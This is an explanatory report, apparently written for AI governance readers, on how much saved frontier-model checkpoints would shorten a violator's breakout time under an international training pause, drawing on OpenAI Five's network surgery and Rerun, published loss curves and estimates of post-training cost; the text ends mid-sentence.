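# Saved frontier AI checkpoints as starting points for new training during a pause

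## What a saved checkpoint is and what it could spare a restarted project

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The biggest models have trillions of them. A developer starts with random weights and runs text through the model on thousands of specialised chips, while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Every so often, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to disk. The model that customers use is also a checkpoint, usually one of the last.

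Some people who fear where this process leads want an international agreement to halt it, at least for the most capable systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft would stop capabilities from advancing while leaving today's applications in use. The weights of existing models would therefore still be stored somewhere. A company or state that later broke the agreement could begin training from those weights instead of from random numbers, so the strength of the agreement depends partly on how large a head start they provide.

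### Training stages, compute and caps

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text that the model has not trained on. The result is a base model, which continues documents well but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then makes it useful, either by training it on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call it mid-training and say it is used to add specialised knowledge and lengthen the texts a model can handle.

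Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) gives a standard rule of thumb that this is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Two of the six operations are for running a token forward through the model, and four are for working out how to correct each weight.

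In *Trinity Large*, the small American developer Arcee AI describes a model it released in early 2026. The model has about 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 13 billion of them, and the rule counts only those. Arcee AI pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A compute cap is a legal limit on that total. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Trinity Large would be just over the 10^24 limit. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from 2025, would also exceed it, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by their estimate.

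Breakout time is how long a project that breaks an agreement would need to reach a capability the agreement forbids. If governments need a year to notice a violation and act on it, a project with a breakout time of four months could reach that capability before they act.

### Bare weights and the full training state

A model's weights are enough to use it, but resuming training exactly where it stopped requires the full training state. According to *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on saving checkpoints quickly, that state consists of the weights, the optimizer's internal values, the position reached in the data and the learning-rate schedule.

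The optimizer is the procedure that turns errors into corrections. The most common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. One, *m*, averages the recent gradients, which are the directions and sizes of correction that recent batches called for. The other, *v*, averages their squares. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, write the update in this form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

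Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight moves more steadily and further when its recent gradients are consistent than when they fluctuate. Developers also keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, because many corrections are too small to change the 16-bit copy used for most of the arithmetic.

Storing all of this takes 14 bytes per parameter, according to *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), or 14 terabytes for a model with one trillion parameters.

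| Component | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of gradients (*m*) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of squared gradients (*v*) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Full training state | 14 | 14 TB |

The records of the learning rate and the place in the data add almost nothing to the total. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons uses a similar figure, 15 TB, for a model of this size. The total depends on the training recipe. If developers keep the two averages in 16 bits, the master copy and averages take 8 bytes per parameter instead of 12, according to *M+Adam* (2026), which would reduce the 14 TB to 10 TB. Any of these versions fits on one large hard drive.

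If only the 2 TB survive, the restarted project loses the fine digits of the weights, the two averages, its place in the learning-rate schedule and the record of which text the model has already seen. Sun and colleagues warn that leaving out the averages can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. These problems are probably less serious than they sound, because the averages reflect only recent steps and soon fill up again. An average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step reflects roughly the last ten steps, and one that keeps 99.9% reflects roughly the last thousand. Pretraining runs last tens of thousands of steps or more.

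Experiments also suggest that losing the averages is not a disaster. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a checkpoint without its averages as a common workflow. In one test there, over 2,500 steps, the run that discarded the averages did better than the run that kept them, but it also got a fresh learning-rate schedule while the other continued with its old one. Better evidence comes from *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026), where researchers deliberately wiped the averages at intervals during pretraining. In a one-billion-parameter model, these resets, combined with randomised rounding of the averages, improved the final loss with negligible overhead. Those averages were stored in low precision, where stale values do more harm than usual, so the improvement may not carry over to other recipes.

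A spike in loss when training restarts does not by itself ruin the run. In the experiments in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), loss jumped sharply at first, with larger jumps at higher learning rates, but after some further steps it fell below its starting point.

The more serious gap is the training data, which even the full 14 TB training state doesn't include. The state records a position in the training text but not the text itself, so a project without the original data, or something as good, has to assemble its own.

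### Why an unfinished checkpoint resumes more easily

The learning rate in the formula above sets how far the weights move at each step. Developers raise it at the start of training and lower it towards the end, because small steps at the end give a lower loss. The older "cosine" schedule lowers the rate gradually over almost the entire run, while the newer "warmup-stable-decay" schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase.

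*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the final drop in learning rate by comparing training to movement through a river valley, where height represents loss. The valley has steep walls, and the river along the bottom runs gently downhill. Lasting progress is movement downstream. At a high learning rate, the model travels downstream quickly but bounces from wall to wall, so its loss looks poor. Lowering the rate lets it settle onto the riverbed, and the loss falls sharply.

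A checkpoint saved before the learning rate drops is therefore a worse product but a better starting point for more training, because the new owner can carry on at the same rate. The owner of a finished checkpoint has to choose between keeping the rate low, which makes progress slow, and raising it again, which pushes the loss back up. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) tested the second choice on a model that had finished pretraining on 300 billion tokens. The researchers raised its learning rate again while training on the same kind of text, so new data could not explain the result. Loss rose in every run where they raised the rate, and it was slow to recover.

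How much this matters depends on the learning rate schedule. Wen and colleagues argue that the damage comes from the long decline of the cosine schedule, and that a short final drop does little harm. In their tests, resuming at the full learning rate straight after a short drop gave a lower loss than resuming from the checkpoint before the drop, for the same total compute, because the model had made some lasting progress during the drop. Their models had at most 1.2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold at frontier scale.

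A similar effect appears in post-training. Yano and colleagues pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some with the learning rate lowered at the end and some with it held constant. The constant-rate models had worse pretraining loss. After further training on example answers, however, they scored slightly higher than the best of the others on an average of three benchmarks, by 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. Yano and colleagues attribute this to a flatter loss landscape around the constant-rate models, which makes them easier to adapt.

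A laboratory that trained a model has good reason to keep full training states from several points in the run, since it needs them to recover from hardware failures. Outsiders have only what the developer released, which is normally the finished model. One exception is Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, a public checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into the Trinity Large run, before any learning rate reduction or post-training. The accompanying page lists the learning rates in use at that point.

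### The case that a pause keeps the work

The strongest version of the argument against leaving old checkpoints alone is that whoever breaks a pause agreement can start from them and do only the remaining training. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, but the result fits on a disk and doesn't degrade with time. A pause forbids further training without removing that result. The closer the surviving models already are to the forbidden capability, the less training remains, so an agreement signed late protects less than the same agreement signed early.

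In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) give strong experimental evidence that old checkpoints are useful starting points for new training. They enlarged finished mixture-of-experts models by copying layers and duplicating experts, then trained them further, going up to 70 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. The resulting models were 10.6% more accurate than models trained from scratch with the same additional compute, and checkpoints that had received more compute produced better new models. The comparison leaves out the compute used for the old training, which is appropriate for a violator who finds a saved checkpoint. But it measures the accuracy gained from equal additional compute, while a treaty designer needs to know how much compute a checkpoint saves in reaching a given accuracy. The percentage gain on benchmarks can't be converted into FLOP without much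 more information.

A violator could reuse the work stored in a checkpoint in three ways. The most direct is to train the checkpoint further, through continued pretraining (more text prediction, starting from the old weights), more post-training, or both. The second is distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of the old one, the teacher. The student can have a different size and architecture. The third is to have the old model write or rewrite text, known as synthetic data, and train a new model on it. Distillation and synthetic data need only a model that runs, so the missing 12 TB of master copy and averages doesn't affect them.

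### The share saved

For any of these routes, the saving is a comparison between two projects with the same target:

share saved = 1 − (cost of reaching the target with the old checkpoint ÷ cost of reaching it without)

Trinity Large gives an easy example. Someone who wanted to reproduce the finished base model from the public 10-trillion-token checkpoint would have 7 of the 17 trillion tokens left to run, at a cost of about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10^24. The share saved is 10/17, or 59%. (The remaining compute is also below the 10^24 ban, unless the cap counts what went into the checkpoint earlier.)

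That example overstates what a checkpoint would usually save, because the target lies on the path the checkpoint was already following. A violator wants something better than the old model. If every old FLOP carries over one for one and methods stand still, the share of compute saved is the old model's compute divided by the compute the target needs. The checkpoint saves a third if the target takes three times the old model's compute, and a tenth if it takes ten times. The share is lower when old training carries over imperfectly, and it can be negative if methods have improved so much that a fresh run takes less compute than repairing an old one.

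In the fraction, the cost with the checkpoint has to include running the teacher or writing the synthetic text, which is substantial for trillions of tokens. The cost without it depends on what else is still available. The developers of Trinity Large trained it from random weights, so it is a from-scratch model in the usual sense, but the makers of its dataset generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it. Such text could still be used even if every model that helped write it were deleted. A project "without the checkpoint" may therefore still have a good deal of old models' work in its training data.

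### The comparison with enriched uranium

The term "breakout" and the idea of measuring work already done both come from nuclear arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and noted common objections to such comparisons, including that AI is digital and hard to detect. The comparison between checkpoints and uranium stocks is narrower than most of these comparisons and includes numbers.

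Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope uranium-235, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 5% for power reactors and about 90% for weapons. The time a country needs to enrich enough uranium for one bomb depends on its enrichment capacity and on the amount and purity of the uranium it already has (Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its capacity and stock to keep that time at a year or more. By May 2025, Iran had long since exceeded those limits, and US defence intelligence estimated the time at probably less than a week.

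Partly enriched uranium is closer to a bomb than its percentage suggests. The physicist John Holdren calculated in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that making one kilogram of 93% uranium takes 19.7 kilograms of 5% reactor fuel. Producing that fuel takes 143.6 units of separation work, and enriching it to 93% takes another 58.0. So 71% of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 5%, and 97% by the time it reaches 60%.

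Like a stock of reactor fuel, a checkpoint stores work that a violator need not repeat, and breakout time depends on both the stock and the capacity to process it. The comparison fails in other respects. Physics fixes the amount of work that enrichment takes, while better methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a model from scratch. Physics also fixes the purity that a bomb needs, but nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. And unlike fuel, weights can be copied by anyone who has them.

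### Compute, calendar time and engineering

A checkpoint can save a much larger share of a project's compute than of its calendar time. Trinity Large's pretraining took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, but the whole effort took six months and $20 million, including salaries, data and three smaller models. Starting from the 10-trillion-token checkpoint would save 59% of the pretraining compute. If the pace were even, that would cut pretraining from 33 days to about 14, saving about 19 days of the six months.

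A hidden project with a tenth of the hardware and the same efficiency would need about 330 days for the full run and 136 from the checkpoint, a difference of more than six months. The fewer chips a violator has, the more time an old checkpoint saves. Saved pretraining does not shorten the post-training that follows, and Arcee AI describes its competitors' reinforcement-learning runs as lasting months at a time.

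Engineering work is harder to quantify, but a checkpoint preserves some of it. Arcee AI doubled the number of ordinary dense layers in its design from three to six to keep the routing of tokens between experts stable, and anyone who continues from its weights inherits that fix without having to rediscover the problem. The resulting design was stable enough that the run finished without a single spike in the loss, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

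The checkpoint file doesn't include the cluster, the software that spreads one model across thousands of chips, or the people who know what to do when training stops. Training stops often. Han and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected. A project that resumes from a checkpoint on a cluster of that size should expect failures at about the same rate, though for fewer days, and it needs a team that can handle them from the start.

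## OpenAI Five: one long training run compared with a fresh one

Measuring the share saved by starting from old weights takes two training runs, one from those weights and one from random weights. Developers seldom do both with a large system, because the run from random weights is expensive and mostly produces something they already have. OpenAI did both in 2019 with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the two runs.

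In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, and a separate copy controlled each hero on its team. It learned by reinforcement learning, playing against itself and older versions of itself. The main training run began on 30 June 2018. On 13 April 2019, the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. By then it had played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, according to OpenAI (2019).

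### Why the team kept the old weights

The game and the network both kept changing during those ten months. Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions with new items and altered rules. OpenAI added parts of the game it had left out at first, and its researchers redesigned the network as they learned what worked. Many of these changes altered the number or meaning of the network's inputs and outputs, so the old weights no longer fitted.

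After a design change, developers commonly retrain from scratch, and OpenAI (2018) described this as its usual practice for each major revision. But OpenAI Five took months to reach a high level of play, and changes came about every two weeks. The team therefore built tools to edit a trained network so that it fitted the new design and still played as well as before, which it called surgery. It performed more than twenty surgeries over the ten-month training run, and many other attempts failed.

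Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of twenty major surgeries, at two months each, would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this a naive comparison, since in practice they would have made fewer changes. Surgery probably helped them less by saving 30 months than by letting them try things they would not otherwise have had time to try. They also say that without the earlier weights they could not have moved to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG.

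### How surgery worked

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) introduced the basic idea in *Net2Net*, working on image recognition. They enlarged a trained network so that the larger one gave the same output for every input. To widen a layer, they copied some of its units along with their incoming weights, then divided the outgoing weights among the copies. If a unit is copied once, each of the two passes on half the original signal, and the next layer receives the same total. To deepen a network, they inserted a layer that at first passed its input through unchanged. In one test, a widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training batches, while a network of the same size trained from random weights needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy.

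OpenAI used a variant. Suppose one layer turns its input *x* into *y*, and the next turns *y* into *z*:

*y* = *W*₁*x* + *b*₁

*z* = *W*₂*y* + *b*₂

The team added units to *y* by giving them random incoming weights, so that they differed from one another, and setting their outgoing weights in *W*₂ to zero. The new units were active but had no effect on the next layer, so *z* stayed exactly the same. Further training then changed the zeros wherever a new unit was useful. Random outgoing weights would have sent noise through the network, and the large corrections that followed would have destroyed learned behaviour.

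The same method worked for new inputs. When the team added timers that showed when certain creatures would appear, it set the weights on those inputs to zero. The network played as before at first, then learned to use the timers.

The team could not always preserve the network's behavior exactly. In August 2018 they doubled its memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which raised the parameter count from about 44 million to 157 million. Units in this layer feed back into one another, so giving the new units large random weights would have disturbed the old units, while setting the weights to zero would have kept the new units permanently identical. The team instead used small random weights, choosing the largest that did not noticeably reduce the system's skill.

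Changes to the rules or the available actions needed a different approach, because the old way of playing might no longer be good. Where it could, the team introduced such a change in a few training games and slowly raised the proportion to 100%. The team learned to do this from its experience with "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero. A hand-written script had decided when to use buyback, and when the team handed that decision to the network all at once, the network made it badly. The network then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped.

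Surgery also disrupted the optimizer's running averages, since their shapes no longer matched the weights. The team set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours after each surgery while the averages adjusted. A few hours is short compared with a ten-month run, which supports the view that a restarted project could manage without the old averages.

Removing parts of the network was harder than adding them, so the team kept obsolete inputs and fixed them at constant values. While debugging a failed surgery, one team member found that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero improved the network in a way that months of training had not. The altered version won about 55% of games against the unaltered one.

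### Rerun

After the match, the team trained a second network from random weights between 18 May and 12 July 2019. This run, called Rerun, used the final version of the game, the final network design and a simpler schedule of training settings.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | About 10 months | About 2 months |
| Training compute, petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| The same in FLOP | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
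| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and produced a much stronger player. The team wanted to know whether the final code could reproduce the original's performance, and they stopped Rerun once it had, though it was still improving. Matching OpenAI Five would have taken less than 150 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP).

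The old weights were valuable while the team was still looking for the right design, because they gave it a strong player on which to test each new idea. Once the team had a working recipe, training from scratch was a more efficient way to get a good player. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the training environment is ready and well understood from the start. They also stress that they could not have done Rerun at the beginning, because they learned how to do it from the long run. A project that has lost the weights but kept the code, settings and simulator is therefore in a much better position than one that has lost everything.

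The five-to-one ratio compares the total compute of the two runs, so it does not show how much a checkpoint saves. That depends on the compute used after the checkpoint, which can be roughly estimated for the last change of game version. The original run's total rose from 770 to 820 petaflop/s-days in the nine days after the OG match, or between 5 and 6 a day. At that pace, the eight days of training between the version change and the match used about 45 petaflop/s-days. If a fresh run to the same level would have used somewhat under 150, starting from the old weights saved up to 70% of the compute. The estimate is crude, since the uncertainty in the totals is as large as the difference between them, and nobody tested whether fewer days would have been enough.

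Berner and colleagues report, however, that the original network levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. If more training could not have raised it to Rerun's level, starting from the old weights would have saved no training towards that more ambitious target.

### How far to trust the factor of five

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) list Rerun as a fivefold gain in efficiency. They note, however, that Valve changed the game's balance about every two weeks during the original run, and that an unknown part of the extra compute went to adapting to these changes. Rerun trained for its whole two months on the final version of the game, while the original had only about 17 days on the last major version before OpenAI shut it down. That probably contributed to Rerun's 98% win rate against the original.

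The compute figures cover only the processors that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to playing the games and running the network during them, so the ratio in dollars could be different. Berner and colleagues also advise taking the original run's figure "with a large grain of salt" because it leaves out all the compute the team used before the last restart from scratch.

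There was also only one run of each kind. In the fresh run, Divine Rapier, an item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies, could make the network's performance decline. The original run introduced the item late, and the team suspects that by then its training rewarded teamwork enough to avoid the problem. With the item banned, the fresh network kept improving.

Nobody established why the original levelled off. Leftover parts and months of improvised changes to the training settings may both have contributed. So may loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found this decline in language models too, even when the mix of training text stayed the same. Larger models kept their plasticity longer but eventually lost it. If that holds for frontier models, a heavily trained checkpoint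 is a worse starting point than its low loss suggests.

### The general argument for reusing earlier training

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues later argued in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that reusing old agents should be the normal way to do reinforcement learning research. They noted that large projects already did this, but with improvised methods. OpenAI's surgery could enlarge a network but could not transfer its skill to an arbitrary new design. The paper's method is distillation followed by further training. A new agent of any design first imitates the old one, then gradually stops imitating it so that it can outperform it.

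On ten Atari games, their student overtook its teacher within 10 million frames of play, though the teacher had trained on 400 million. They also tried continuing to train an old agent with a better optimizer and a lower learning rate. It needed 20 million more frames to match a fresh agent trained on 400 million, so the training took a few hours on one graphics chip instead of a week. Part of that gain came from an improved learning rule that the fresh agent lacked.

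The advantage did not always last. When a simulated humanoid learned to run, the agent with a teacher led for the first 10 million steps, but then the agent trained from scratch caught up. Earlier training helped most in steering high-altitude balloons, where the teacher had trained for 40 days on a large distributed system. With a budget of 10 to 12 hours, no agent trained from scratch matched the teacher. Two new agents that learned from the teacher matched or beat it, and training the teacher further worked best. Agarwal and colleagues wanted researchers to publish more checkpoints so that groups without industrial resources could build on them, though they acknowledged that this could also make harmful applications easier.

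### From a game to language models

OpenAI Five's example probably understates how useful old weights would be for training a language model. Each new version of Dota 2 invalidated some of what the network had learned, whereas most of what a language model learns from text stays true. Rerun was also small by current standards, using about a hundredth of the compute that Arcee AI used to pretrain Trinity Large. Its simulator could generate unlimited new games, while training a new language model requires finding trillions of tokens of text. In the other direction, Rerun benefited from what one team had learned in less than a year, while language-model developers have had much longer to make training from scratch more efficient.

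Function-preserving growth works on language models, at least small ones. *μpscaling small models* (2026) widened a trained GPT-2, an early language model, and continued training until it matched the best loss of a wide model trained from scratch. This took 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, on top of 1.06 × 10^19 for the original small model. The two together took less compute than training the wide model from scratch, so starting from the existing small model saved at least 62% of the compute needed to train the wide one from scratch.

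That result uses the level the fresh model reached as its target. With longer training, a fresh model can pull ahead, as Rerun did. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, researchers stacked copies of a trained model's layers to grow it from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters. The grown models were ahead at first, but their progress slowed, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch eventually overtook them.

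Surgery on language models also takes skill. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes growing a model with 1.78 billion active parameters into a mixture-of-experts model with about 119 billion in total, using single machines with eight graphics chips. Without a matching run from scratch, the report cannot show how much compute the inherited weights saved. Some of the mistakes it describes, which Shravan calls the expensive ones, broke something the run depended on but still left a checkpoint that looked sound or a plausible loss.

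## GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: several generations from similar pretraining

OpenAI kept changing the shape of OpenAI Five's network, but language-model developers can also leave pretraining mostly unchanged and focus on post-training. In late 2026, two developers published figures that give a rough idea of how much they gained this way. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

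Pachocki and Kaplan were arguing about how to slow AI development. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that such a limit would miss what models learn afterwards from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples also suggest what someone could do during a pause with an old base model and better post-training.

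### What the loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the probability it gave to "chocolate" and computes the negative natural logarithm. Repeating this for all *N* tokens of a test text and averaging gives the loss:

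loss = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln(probability given to the correct token)

A token the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a 100% chance adds nothing. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model in late 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 47%.

OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which they have not trained on. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff who joked that a model is its loss on this code, which they considered their best test text because they knew it was not public.

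Anthropic's losses are much lower, at 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this doesn't mean Claude predicts text better. Some text is easier to predict, and smaller tokens are easier to predict than larger ones. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units.

### Higher scores at the same loss

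Kaplan measured capability with Anthropic's internal version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The losses and Anthropic scores below come from Kaplan's charts, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. The last column shows Epoch AI's own scores.

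| Model | Release | Loss (company's own scale) | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
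| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose by 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. Before the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and then answer, the best score on the index rose by about 6 points a year. At that rate, 22 points would have taken more than three and a half years. Anthropic's score rose by about 10 points in eight months with no change in loss.

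Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so small differences between the companies mean little. The gains within each company are more reliable, and Epoch AI found roughly the same gains, though it put the rise from GPT-4o to o3 at 18 points.

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve its models by pretraining on a much larger scale. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but it scored 12 points below o3. It would have been the first to reach a limit on loss alone, even though it was weaker than o3.

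Some of the improvement requires extra computation each time someone uses the model. Reasoning models generate far more text per question than GPT-4o did, so a violator who turned an old base model into a reasoning model would need more chips to run it, as well as chips to train it.

The flat stretch may have lasted longer than the table covers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI's scores for those two models are 126 and 153. However, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the loss chart may not correct for this.

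### Whether these models share weights

Equal loss does not prove that OpenAI trained o1 from GPT-4o's weights, or that Anthropic trained three Sonnets from one base. A developer who repeats the same pretraining recipe with slightly newer data will get nearly the same loss from a new set of weights. Even quite different models can have similar losses. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 do, although GPT-5.5 came out fourteen months later, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

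The release timing is some evidence that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's pretraining for o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 only four months after GPT-4o, and outside estimates put a large pretraining run at three to four months. A fresh run for o1 would have had to overlap with the work on GPT-4o, and it would have brought no improvement in loss. The three Sonnets have identical losses to three decimal places, which makes a shared base likely for them too. The small difference between o1 and o3 could come from a little more pretraining on the same weights or from a new run.

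Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually name the base model they used. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 133.1 for the original V3.

The uncertainty matters less for a pause than it might seem. If OpenAI did pretrain a new base for o3, that base predicted OpenAI's code no better than the old one, which suggests that the old one would have served nearly as well. This could be wrong, because a newer base may have been trained on more worked solutions and other text that prepares it for reinforcement learning, and such text might not improve its predictions of OpenAI's internal code.

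Kaplan notes that developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining. The models that Yano and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate had a worse loss but better results after post-training.

### How much of the bill a base model covers

Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods then cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could use these methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million.

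A violator who already has the $20 million base would pay only the last $2 million, and so save 91%. But post-training did not stay cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase its compute tenfold every four months, and expected growth like that to last not much more than a year. Keeping the base the same and raising only the post-training gives these savings:

| Post-training needed | Total from scratch | Cost with the old base | Share saved |
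|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $22 million | $2 million | 91% |
| $20 million | $40 million | $20 million | 50% |
| $200 million | $220 million | $200 million | 9% |

The dollar amounts are only illustrations, but the pattern would be the same with other amounts. The more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the less a base model is worth to someone who still has to do that training.

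A violator could usually start from the finished product instead of the base, though, and so keep the earlier reinforcement learning too. Suppose the product has already had $20 million of post-training, the target needs $200 million of it, and all the earlier training carries over. The violator then pays $180 million instead of $220 million, a saving of 18%. That is twice the saving from the base alone, but still a small part of the total cost.

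These sums cover only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, far above the cost of any single run in the example. Much of that money went into working out how to train the models.

### Why reinforcement learning may become expensive

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford AIGI, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect the cost of post-training to keep growing. He compares how much a model can learn from each token it processes in pretraining and in reinforcement learning.

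In pretraining, the model is shown the correct next token after each prediction. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, but a model that has already learned a lot can predict much of that, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single success or failure signal. That signal provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90%, it provides about 0.47 bits.

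Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by models of o1's generation, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, an attempt might run to a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, Ord estimates that this training is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than pretraining.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord is cautious about drawing conclusions from them. Developers can give credit for partial success, which provides more than one bit of information. A bit about whether a solution works may also be much more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that the limits are a poor measure of how useful the training is.

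Ord's explanation for that success is that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the particular tasks they are trained on, while pretraining improves them at nearly everything. If he is right, the index overstates how much more capable o3 is in general, because developers trained it on the same kinds of mathematics and programming problems that benchmarks contain. This would reassure a treaty designer who worries about generally superhuman AI, but less so one who worries about a single dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers or doing AI research, because a violator could train an old model on that skill.

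### Open models at a fixed loss

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when pretraining stays equally good, using open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, Ivanov collected 19 reasoning models for which both a score on Epoch AI's index and the base model were available. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to one trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in how they cut text into tokens, and fitted this equation:

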